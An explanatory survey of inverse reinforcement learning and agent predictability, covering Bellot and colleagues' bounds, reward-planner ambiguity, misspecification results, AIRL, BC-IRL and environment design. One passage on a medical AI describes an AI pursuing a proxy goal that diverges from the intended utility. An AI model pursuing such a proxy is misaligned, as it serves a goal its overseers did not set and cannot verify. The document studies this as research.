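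An agent is grounded in an environment if it is right about the effects of its own decisions there. Formally, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the recorded variables, P_d for their actual probabilities when the agent takes d, and P̂_d for their probabilities in the agent's world model. An agent that has trained for a long time in the environment is plausibly grounded in it. If it is, the observer can predict what it will do there by finding the decision with the highest average utility.

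In a new environment, the agent's choice depends on its preference gap:

Δ(d over d\*) = average utility the agent expects from d − average utility it expects from d\*

The gap lies between −1 and 1, and the agent prefers d when the gap is positive. The observer can't calculate the gap, but can find its lowest value across all world models consistent with the record. If that value is above zero, the agent will not choose d\*. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

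### When a decision can be ruled out

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues covers a change that fixes some variable Z at a value z for everyone. Let c be what the agent observes about the case at hand. For each decision d, the observer takes three numbers from the record: p, the share of cases with both c and Z = z; q, the share in which Z has some other value; and m, the average utility in the cases that make up p. The lowest and highest average utility that a grounded agent could expect from d are:

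Low(d) = mp / (p + q)

High(d) = (mp + q) / (p + q)

The agent is weakly predictable if and only if some pair of decisions d and d\* satisfies Low(d) > High(d\*). If no pair does, then for any two decisions, the agent could prefer either one, depending on which of the world models that fit the whole record it holds.

The formulas become much simpler if the agent observes nothing about the case and Y is either 0 or 1. The observer can then rule out d\* when:

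P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d\*(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1

Training has taught the agent what happens in cases where Z already equals z. In all other cases, the agent might believe that fixing Z at z makes d fail every time and d\* succeed every time. The observer can rule out d\* only if d still does better than d\* under these beliefs.

Bellot and colleagues apply this to a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Y is 1 if the patient does well, and Z is 1 or 0 depending on the patient's blood pressure. Patients come in five equally common types, which the AI can't tell apart.

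| Patient type | Z | Does well on treatment 0 | Does well on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of these patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a grounded AI prescribes treatment 1. Now a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but the record doesn't show how the other three types respond when Z is 1.

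Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both reproduce the table. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 works for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 works for 80%. An AI with the first model would prescribe treatment 1, and an AI with the other model would switch to treatment 0.

In the table, patients with Z = 1 who do well on treatment 1 make up 0.4 of the total, and those with Z = 1 who do badly on treatment 0 make up 0.2. The lowest possible preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record has still narrowed the possible gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

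A better record of outcomes wouldn't have helped. Neither term in the condition can exceed 0.4, the share of patients with Z = 1, so their sum can't exceed 0.8. If the decision doesn't influence Z, the observer can't exclude anything unless the value that the change imposes occurred in more than half of the training cases.

An observer who assumes more can predict more. Among patients whose Z was already 1, treatment 1 worked every time and treatment 0 half the time. An AI that expected patients on the second drug to respond the same way would certainly prescribe treatment 1. This expectation is reasonable if no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Bellot and colleagues show that the range also narrows under a milder assumption, that no such factor remains once the agent takes some recorded variable into account.

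### More environments and weaker assumptions

An agent grounded in several environments is easier to predict. For each decision, the observer can use whichever environment gives the tightest limit, so an extra environment never widens the range. Suppose the hospital fixes both blood pressure and diet. If 80% of ordinary patients have the required blood pressure, 50% have the required diet, and the two are unrelated, only 40% have both. But if the AI has also trained on a ward where everyone gets that diet, 80% of the patients there match the new conditions, and the observer may be able to rule out a treatment.

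If the agent learns that something about blood pressure will change but not what, the observer can predict nothing, because the lowest gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the record contains (Theorem 3). Some information about the new environment helps. Suppose the agent moves to an older population and learns that 90% of these patients have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with Z = 1, the lowest gaps are then at least −0.55 and −1. The true limits may be higher, because this result, unlike Theorem 1, isn't exact.

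Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the agent's beliefs are exactly right in training. If its probability for any event can be off by up to 0.1, they estimate the lowest gaps in the second-drug example at −0.55 and −0.88. They found these figures by random sampling, which can miss the worst case. Calculating the worst case directly gives −0.6 and −0.9. They also consider an agent that overlooks small differences in utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the lowest gap exceeds a threshold λ.

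A more troubling possibility is that the agent pursues a proxy, a goal that correlated with the observed utility in training but differs from it. The medical AI might have developed its own measure of health, Y\*, while the observer records only the intended one, Y. Bellot and colleagues assume that when Y is good, Y\* is also good with probability at least 0.9. The lowest gaps then become 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

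These figures are only slightly worse than −0.4 and −0.8, but the formula behind them can never give a positive number, because a probability minus one is never above zero. So with this assumption alone, no record could rule out any decision. The assumption doesn't cover patients for whom Y is bad, so the AI's own measure might count all of them as healthy. To rule out a decision, the observer would also have to assume that Y\* is usually bad when Y is.

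These limits apply to any agent that fits the definitions, however strange its world model, so they are more useful for showing when a guarantee is impossible than for forecasting what a typical agent will do. A forecaster who considers some world models more plausible than others can still give a probability. The analysis also assumes that the observer has a record of what follows every decision, including those the agent normally avoids, which is more than an observer would normally have. Bellot and colleagues suggest that an agent might supply this record by exploring before it settles on a policy.

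An observer also learns little from the record about how the agent judges its own decisions. The observer can put an upper limit on how much harm the agent believes it causes, but can never tell from its behaviour whether it considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a person's group makes no difference to the outcome. This matters less to a forecaster, unless the agent acts on those judgements.

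### Rewards and planning errors that fit the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues allow the agent to have false beliefs about the world but assume it plans well given those beliefs. People also make systematic planning errors, which are hard to distinguish from preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer who knows a person's whole policy could work out both the person's reward and the planner that produced the policy.

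Without further assumptions, we cannot infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

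- an indifferent planner, which always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for every other action;
- an anti-greedy planner, which picks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action the person takes.

None of these absurd pairs can be much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind, at least in a reasonable programming language. Any program that outputs a correct planner and reward can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines then turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs.

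Favouring simple explanations of behaviour also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and have the planner reverse it back before planning, we get the same policy from a program that is only slightly longer. But the new planner and reward describe a person who hates everything they pursue and consistently fails to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such differences.

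### Whether the ambiguity harms prediction

Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with what people want. They assume the observer knows a person's full policy, and point out that such an observer can predict the person's actions perfectly. So whether the ambiguity matters to a forecaster depends on what happens in a world the known policy doesn't cover.

Suppose roadworks stretch the highway trip from 20 minutes to two hours, and the commuter, who has always taken the highway, hears about it in advance. The explanations give these forecasts:

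| Planner | Reward | Forecast during the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| True planner | True reward | Free road |
| True planner with the sign reversed | True reward with the sign reversed | Free road |
| Indifferent | Zero | Highway |
| Greedy | 1 for each old action | Highway |

The reversed pair always gives the same forecasts as the true pair, because the two reversals cancel in every world. A forecaster could therefore use it without ever noticing the error. But an observer who relied on the reversed reward to help the commuter would do serious harm.

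The indifferent and greedy pairs give wrong forecasts because they are forms of behaviour cloning and repeat the old policy. In the states the agent visited, the greedy planner's reward is the same as the one Lazzati and Metelli's centroid gives for a perfect planner.

Watching the person in more environments helps a forecaster, even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann warn, it doesn't necessarily resolve the ambiguity. If the commuter switched to the free road during earlier roadworks, "always take the highway" no longer fits. An indifferent planner can still fit if its built-in policy lists what to do in each world. But that list gets longer with every new world, while a rule such as "take the quicker road unless the toll is too high" stays the same length. An absurd pair that is short and correct in many worlds would have to contain such a rule, so it would probably forecast well in the next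 world too, even with a reward of zero.

The more realistic danger is an ordinary bias that the record doesn't reveal. Suppose the commuter takes the highway every morning, and an electronic tag automatically pays the 2-euro toll. This behaviour fits a commuter who values a minute at 0.30 euros and takes the toll into account, but it also fits one who values a minute at only 0.10 euros and never thinks about tolls that the tag pays.

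If the tunnel costs 6 euros and accepts the tag, the first commuter takes the free road, because saving 13 minutes is worth only 3.90 euros to them. The second takes the tunnel without noticing the toll. If the tunnel charges 3 euros in cash, the first commuter takes it, while the second notices the toll and takes the free road. The observer has to know both what error the commuter makes and whether the new situation will trigger it.

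### Christiano's argument about mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that modelling people's mistakes is the hard part of inferring their goals. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable description of roughly what this person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it far from solved.

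Christiano's reason is that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, provides no guidance. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. To act better than the person, a machine must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and the data contain no labels for them. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He doubts that it is any easier to describe how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals than to describe all of their behaviour.

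Most of this difficulty disappears for a forecaster. The table in Christiano's thought experiment is already a perfect forecast, and "more accurate models are better" is the right standard for forecasting. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to make it possible to predict people relatively well, and is interested in the problems that would remain.

But real observers have a record from only a few situations, not the table, so they use a reward and a planner to extend that record to new situations. A forecaster needs to know that the agent will ignore the tag's tolls again at the next toll gate with a tag reader, but not whether ignoring them is a mistake or a preference for not thinking about money.

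### A student who waits until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which assuming the wrong planner model makes an observer confident in a wrong answer. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or waits, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows the utility of working and wants to infer R.

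Waiting brings no benefit, so a perfect planner would do the task on the first day if R is worth the effort, and never otherwise. But Alice does it on the ninth day.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers. One assumed that Alice plans well apart from some random noise. After six days of waiting, this observer was very confident that R was below 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the task to do it. When she did it on the last day, the observer attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and after nine days of observation its estimate of R was roughly back where it had started.

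The second observer allowed for Alice discounting hyperbolically, meaning that she is most impatient about delays that start right now. If a cost one day away feels half as large as the same cost today, then working tomorrow always seems better than working today, as long as tomorrow is before the deadline. Alice puts the task off each day, expecting to do it the next. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, and she works if R seems large enough. The second observer never became confident that she didn't care.

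The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If her teacher moves the next deadline to the third day and she is a hyperbolic discounter who cares about the task, she will do it that day. An observer who used the first model and stopped watching after day six would forecast that she never does it. An observer who saw all nine days and concluded that she is very noisy would spread the probability across the three days without favouring the last.

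A model can make this kind of error and still predict most of the observed actions correctly. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model with the right goal but a small mistake in how the tasks lead to it could easily do worse. But if the goal disappeared on day 50, for example because an exam was cancelled, only the second model would predict that the person stops.

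Steinhardt and Evans aren't convinced that knowing the right goal helps to predict the details of behaviour. They accept that the idea is reasonable, since someone who studies for an exam behaves differently from someone who studies for pleasure. But they point to language modelling, where for a long time models that predicted each word from the few words before it outperformed models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reason to think the structure was real.

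### Which planner errors a forecast can survive

A wrong planner model doesn't make predictions worse in the environment where the observer recorded the agent. If the reward can take any form, a soft planner can reproduce every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, so the observer will always find a reward that fits, and that reward will absorb the planner model's errors.

Skalse and Abate asked when the inferred reward would still be good enough by two standards. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward in the recorded environment. The stricter one requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order. The answer depends on which planner model the observer assumes.

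| Assumed planner model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | None | None |
| Ramachandran and Amir's soft planner | Any, if the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy planner | No simple description | A wrong temperature only |

Ramachandran and Amir's model performs best. Even if an agent were careful with important decisions and careless with trivial ones, the observer would still correctly identify the best policies, as long as the agent chooses the best action most often. This doesn't cover Alice's procrastination, because on most days she doesn't choose the best action.

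A forecaster needs the probabilities of the actions as well as the best policy, so even the best entry in the table is only partly reassuring. Assuming the wrong temperature, however, does not harm the forecast. If the observer assumes an agent half as noisy as the real one, the inferred reward is half as large. Planning with that reward and the same assumed temperature then gives exactly the right probabilities, even in a new environment, as long as the agent's consistency doesn't change.

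None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose an employee is indifferent between 80 euros today and a 100-euro bonus in a year, so their discount factor is 0.8. An observer who assumes 0.9 and doesn't know how much the employee values the bonus will conclude that it is worth about 89 euros on arrival, since 0.9 × 89 is about 80. The observer's forecasts about bonuses one year away will all be correct. But if the company delays the bonus to two years, the employee values it at 64 euros today, while the observer estimates 72. If the company then offers 70 euros today instead, the employee will take the money, but the observer will forecast that they will wait.

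In this example, a smaller error does less harm. If the observer assumed a discount factor of 0.81, their figure would be 64.80 euros, and the forecast would be wrong only for offers between 64 and 64.80 euros. But Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one, with a STARC distance of about 0.5. They had earlier expected small errors to have small effects.

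These cases involve rewards with large parts that cancel. Suppose a reward includes a bonus and a penalty of about 1,000 each, one step apart, that cancel exactly at a discount factor of 0.90. At 0.91, they leave a remainder of 10, which may be larger than everything the agent actually cares about. An observer who can rule out such rewards avoids the problem, and in the bonus example only one number was unknown. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* warns that the true reward must remain among those the observer considers.

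Another theorem in the same work shows that, for any planner model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including both soft planners, almost identical policies can come from rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite orders. This result matters less for forecasts. Suppose one driver takes the north road 51% of the time and another takes it 49% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, so the STARC distance between their rewards is 1. An observer who confuses the two drivers makes the largest possible error about their preferences, but the forecast is off by only two percentage points. The forecast could be much further off if the reward is then used in a different environment.

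The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work which found that this error can sometimes be catastrophic. For example, a lorry driver might take the toll highway because the free road has a low bridge, so the highway trips contain no information about how the driver values time. An observer who doesn't know about the bridge would conclude that the driver values a minute at more than 0.13 euros, then forecast with certainty that the driver will pay 1 euro for the tunnel.

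### Evidence that better planner models help

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which a small error in the planner model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. They set aside the ambiguity described in the previous section by assuming that the right planner model would identify a single reward.

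Hong and colleagues showed that when actions are continuous, as in steering, an observer can get a person's reward badly wrong even if the person behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts. Their example changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that happen to be recorded, which they consider unlikely in practice.

Their good news requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. They then prove that:

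average of (inferred parameters − true parameters)² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(person ‖ model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the log loss. A better planner model therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence itself for people who misjudge the dynamics or are too short-sighted, but these limits are very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit for misjudged dynamics is 800 times the error in the transition probabilities. An error of 0.01 would allow a divergence of 8, whereas the very poor 2% forecast for the tunnel had a divergence of 0.95.

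Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a cloned policy on all ten players' flights and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the observer's planner model step by step from near-perfect play towards the cloned policy, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank.

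This supports the view that better planner models are worth the effort, though the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and the "person" was an average of ten people. The experiment also measured the accuracy of the inferred reward, not of forecasts in a new environment. Hong and colleagues explain that they can't put an upper limit on the loss of performance in an unknown test environment, because its dynamics might magnify a small error in the reward.

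*Human irrationality* (2021) compared how much irrational behaviour and a wrong planner model each harm reward inference. In random MDPs and a driving simulation, an observer who knew what kind of irrationality the agent had could infer the reward fairly well, and some kinds of irrationality even helped. Assuming a soft planner for every agent did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted agent plans at most four steps ahead, so it heads for a nearby reward without considering a distant one. An observer who assumes a soft planner can explain this only by inferring that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. If someone moved the larger reward to within four steps, the agent would go for it, but an observer who had inferred that the two were about equally good would be unsure which one it would choose.

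### Learning the errors from the agent's behaviour

The observer can try to infer the planner model together with the reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in 2016 for a short list of biases, including hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. The second observer in Alice's example uses the same approach. It works when the true bias is on the list and the record contains behaviour that a rational agent with some other reward would be unlikely to show. For example, such an agent would be unlikely to finish on the last possible day but might well choose the highway with an electronic tag.

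In 2018, Reddy and colleagues took a similar approach to false beliefs. Their method infers the dynamics the person seems to assume, and Hong and colleagues report that this made the inferred reward more accurate. If a player underestimates gravity, the observer would predict each action by planning with the gravity the player imagines, then use real gravity to work out where the spacecraft goes. The forecast extends to a new landing site only if the player holds the same false belief there. A player who misjudges gravity probably does so everywhere, but a commuter who is wrong about one road may know the next one well.

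A more ambitious aim is to learn an agent's biases without starting from a list of possible ones. One attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising starts with a flexible planner that behaves like a soft planner, then adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic errors. This starting point assumes that the agent is close to rational, which behaviour can't confirm, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some such assumption is unavoidable. In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from a person's behaviour on many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

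Researchers are still building specific limitations into the planner. For instance, the 2026 road-crossing study by Kim and colleagues modelled people's foresight as depending on their situation. However, its poor log loss suggests that a more realistic planner doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

### Becoming less certain when the agent is surprising

An observer who can't identify the agent's error can still notice that something is wrong. In 2018 Fisac and colleagues proposed that a robot moving near people should treat the reliability of its model of how they plan as unknown. The model is a soft planner with a factor β that plays the same role as α in Ramachandran and Amir's rule, so all actions are equally likely when β is zero. The robot updates its estimate of β by Bayes' rule after every step the person takes.

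Suppose a robot is predicting the steps of a pedestrian who is crossing a square, apparently towards a station, and who can either continue or turn aside at each step. Continuing earns 2.2 more reward than turning aside, so the robot's forecast that the pedestrian will continue is 90% if β is 1 and 50% if β is 0. The robot starts out 90% sure that β is 1, which gives a combined forecast of 86%. The pedestrian then turns aside twice in a row, perhaps to avoid a puddle that the robot can't see. The probability of two such steps is 0.1², or 1%, if β is 1, and 0.5², or 25%, if β is 0. The robot's confidence that β is 1 therefore drops to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.025), or about 26%, and its forecast for continuing drops to about 61%.

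If the pedestrian turns aside a third time, the robot's log loss for that step is 0.93, compared with 2.30 if it had kept β at 1. The robot also has a reason to leave more room, because its forecast now allows for the pedestrian going almost anywhere. But its model still doesn't include the puddle, and an observer who guessed that the pedestrian was avoiding it could give a much more precise forecast.

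This method can adjust only after the agent has departed from the model. A robot that watches someone take many steps can observe a departure within seconds. But an observer who has seen years of highway trips that fit the model perfectly would have a high estimate of β on the morning the tunnel opens, and no warning that the commuter ignores any toll the tag pays.

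## Simulated agents whose true reward is known

When a forecast about a person fails, the observer can rarely tell whether the reward, the planner model or the person's beliefs caused the error. In a simulation, the experimenter controls all three. The experimenter writes a reward function and trains an agent on it by ordinary reinforcement learning. An observer program infers a reward from recordings of the agent, without access to the true reward. The experimenter then changes the environment, perhaps by moving a wall, trains a new policy there on the inferred reward, and measures how much true reward this policy earns.

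Two other policies help to interpret the score. The agent's old policy, run unchanged in the new environment, shows whether inferring a reward helped. A policy trained there on the true reward shows how much of any failure comes from the training algorithm.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments of this kind with a method called adversarial IRL (AIRL), which later work still uses as a baseline. AIRL trains a policy π to imitate the agent and a classifier to tell the two apart. Given a state and an action, the classifier estimates the probability that they came from the agent:

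D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The policy's reward is f plus the soft planner's bonus for randomness. Training ends when the classifier does no better than chance. D is then 1/2 everywhere, so f(s, a) equals log π(a | s), and π matches the agent's policy. This f is the same reward as Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for the maximum causal entropy planner, so it rewards the agent for repeating its old actions.

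Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h absorb any potential shaping, and the observer transfers only g, which depends only on the state. g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected.

In random environments with 16 states, the version of AIRL whose reward depends only on the state recovered the true reward and led to the best policy under new dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on actions did little better than acting at random. In a small maze, a wall forced the agent to go round on the left during training and on the right during the test. The state-only version was the only one that reached the goal consistently, while the version with action rewards favoured the old path, which was now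 blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", trained to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the inferred reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A copied policy scored −59 and didn't move forwards. The crawl is an impressive way of doing the task, but a forecaster needs to predict how an ant with the true reward would move after adapting to its injury. The crawling policy probably moves quite differently, since it scored less than half as much as the policy trained on the true reward.

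These successes also depend on restricting the learned reward to states, which suited the rewards the experimenters had written. The restriction would not suit an agent that likes a particular action for its own sake, as at the junction with swapped destinations. It can also lower performance even when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that allowed action rewards. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined whether state-only rewards work equally well with different training algorithms, and introduced a hybrid framework to improve transfer.

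### Rewards that peak where the agent has been

Maximum-entropy methods raise the reward for what the agent did and lower it for what the current policy does instead. If the reward has only two weights, for minutes and euros, each adjustment changes the reward on every road. But a neural network can give almost every state a separate reward, so it can fit the recordings by assigning high reward to the recorded states and low reward to all others. Once the policy follows the recorded paths, the observed and expected visit counts match, and training no longer corrects the reward elsewhere.

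*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a point that moves across a plane to a goal at the centre. Four recorded paths to the goal formed an X. AIRL inferred a high reward along the arms of the X and a uniformly low one between them, so a policy starting between the arms had nothing to guide it.

Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces. It improves a policy on a trial reward for one step, then measures how far the policy's actions in the recorded states are from the agent's:

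loss = average of (π(s) − a)²

The method differentiates through the policy's learning step to calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed this loss, then adjusts the reward to reduce the loss. The policy explores as it learns, so the reward also has to guide it back from places the agent never visited. For the moving point, the learned reward was a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

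From new starting points, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 0.36 for an exact maximum-entropy method. These averages come from only three training runs, and the standard errors for the other two methods were larger than their averages. With three times as much training, AIRL's policy reached 0.08, so most of its apparent failure came from stopping training too soon. But AIRL's reward would still be a poor basis for predicting the agent's route, which the final distance doesn't measure. A policy trained on that reward might well go to the nearest arm of the X and follow it to the centre, whereas the real agent would head straight for the goal.

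Szot and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. The recorded goals came from a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes. The table shows how often each method reached the goal.

| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | AIRL policy, unchanged | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
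| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

In the middle row, even AIRL's reward does much better than either copied policy, but in the largest cube it loses this advantage completely. Results in the original setting gave no sign of this, because AIRL and BC-IRL both reached at least 96% of goals there.

### Rewards that can't train a second agent

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) reports a more basic failure in inferring the part of a reward that should apply across many tasks, such as a preference about how fast to move. The agent trained during the inference process behaved as desired, but a new agent trained from scratch on the final reward did not learn the behaviour. The inferred reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

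The low correlation is weak evidence by itself, since potential shaping can lower it without changing what a perfect planner would do. Failed retraining is also ambiguous. *EvIL* (2024) points out that IRL can recover a badly shaped reward, from which an ordinary training algorithm learns very slowly, and proposes adding a shaping term to speed up retraining. It also identifies a deeper problem, which is that modern methods alternate between small changes to the reward and small changes to the policy. The policy therefore learns from a series of rewards, and the last one may not produce the same behaviour alone.

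Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which resembles AIRL but doesn't try to recover a reward, is an extreme case. As Fu and colleagues note, its classifier ends up giving 1/2 to every state and action. A policy trained from scratch on that output would learn nothing, even though the classifier had helped to train a very good imitator. So even when a trained policy reproduces the agent's behaviour, the reward learned with it may be useless for forecasting what the agent will do.

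### Choosing environments where plausible rewards disagree

One remedy is to record the agent in several environments, and simulations make it easy to choose them. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the observer pick the next environment T by solving:

max over T of min over π of E[V\*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

E averages over the rewards R that the observer still considers plausible, V\* is the best achievable value, and V(π, R, T) is the value of policy π. If one policy is best under every plausible reward, the expression is zero and the observer has little to gain from that environment. The expression is large when the plausible rewards require conflicting behaviour.

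In a maze with three goals and strips of lava, an agent that always starts in the same place goes to the nearest goal, so an observer learns nothing about the other two from its journeys. The observer made the agent go elsewhere by adding walls. The reward inferred from two journeys in each of three mazes with chosen walls showed all three goals and the lava strips, while three mazes with random walls were not enough.

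The method also did well in larger simulations, where Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the inferred rewards in ten new environments per task, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. In a continuous maze, rewards inferred from chosen environments scored 71, compared with 53 for random environments and 52 for a single environment. More recordings from a single environment did not significantly improve the results. But random environments did slightly better than chosen ones for two simulated robots, the hopper (56 against 52) and the half-cheetah (40 against 35), so variety may have mattered more than selection there.

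On a third robot, the swimmer, behaviour cloning scored 130, compared with 69 for the reward inferred from chosen environments. A score above 100 means the robot outperformed the expert, so the scores measure how well the robot does the task, not how accurately each method predicts the expert's behaviour.

### Watching where most remains to be learned

Villin and colleagues treat the choice of environments more formally. Their observer can record a soft planner under any of a fixed set of dynamics and tries to find a reward that works well under all of them. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows the planner's temperature.

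What an observer can learn about the weights depends on which of the available dynamics P the agent acts under. Villin and colleagues measure this by the curvature of the agent's best achievable value. For a direction v, meaning a combined change to the weights, the curvature I(v, P) measures how sensitive the agent's policy is to that change. It is zero for potential shaping and for rewards in places the agent can't reach, so the observer can't learn about these by watching the agent under P for longer. The remaining directions form the identifiable subspace of P. The sum of these subspaces over all available dynamics gives everything the observer could learn from them.

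The observer begins with a warm-up, recording the agent under each of the dynamics in turn. This is necessary because the curvature depends on the true weights, and an observer with a poor estimate could misjudge which dynamics are informative. After the warm-up, the observer computes the information gain for each of the dynamics:

gain(P) = largest value, over all v, of I(v, P) / (information about v collected so far)

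The observer then records the agent where the gain is highest. For example, the observer may learn a lot about how a commuter weighs tolls from dry-weather trips, but little about how the commuter weighs jams. Recording the commuter during a week of jammed tunnels would then have a high gain.

The same quantity limits the error of the forecast. After the warm-up, the regularised value gap under P is at most gain(P) × β², where β² is a measure of statistical error that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Each recording in the most informative dynamics reduces the gains that remain, and Villin and colleagues show that the largest falls roughly as 1/n after n rounds. The value gap therefore falls at the same rate. Ignoring logarithms, it is proportional to:

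(effective number of weights × number of identifiable directions) / number of recorded journeys

The number of available dynamics affects only the length of the warm-up. An observer who cycled through a thousand nearly identical environments would waste most of the recordings. For dynamics outside the set, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that no available environment reveals, and more recordings don't reduce that term.

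Villin and colleagues tested this on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. The observer had ten training environments and 100 recorded journeys. Actions had certain outcomes in the training environments but random outcomes in the 1,000 test environments. The table gives the worst value gap in the test environments, multiplied by 100, for moderately and highly varied training sets.

| Method | Moderately varied | Highly varied |
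|---|---|---|
| Highest gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Highest gain after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

The last two rows show that, with recordings from only one environment, the inferred reward did worse than a cloned policy in both columns. The observer gave every state and action its own weight, so nothing ruled out rewards that fitted the recordings by accident. Inferring a reward became clearly better than cloning only when the observer saw the agent under several dynamics. When those dynamics were highly varied, most of the improvement came from the choice of where to watch the agent.

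Because the expert is a soft planner, the value gap also measures prediction error. For 100-step journeys at a temperature of 0.05, a gap of 0.126 corresponds to an average divergence of about 0.025 per step. That is close to the divergence for the commuter, who was forecast to take the tunnel 31% of the time but took it 40% of the time.

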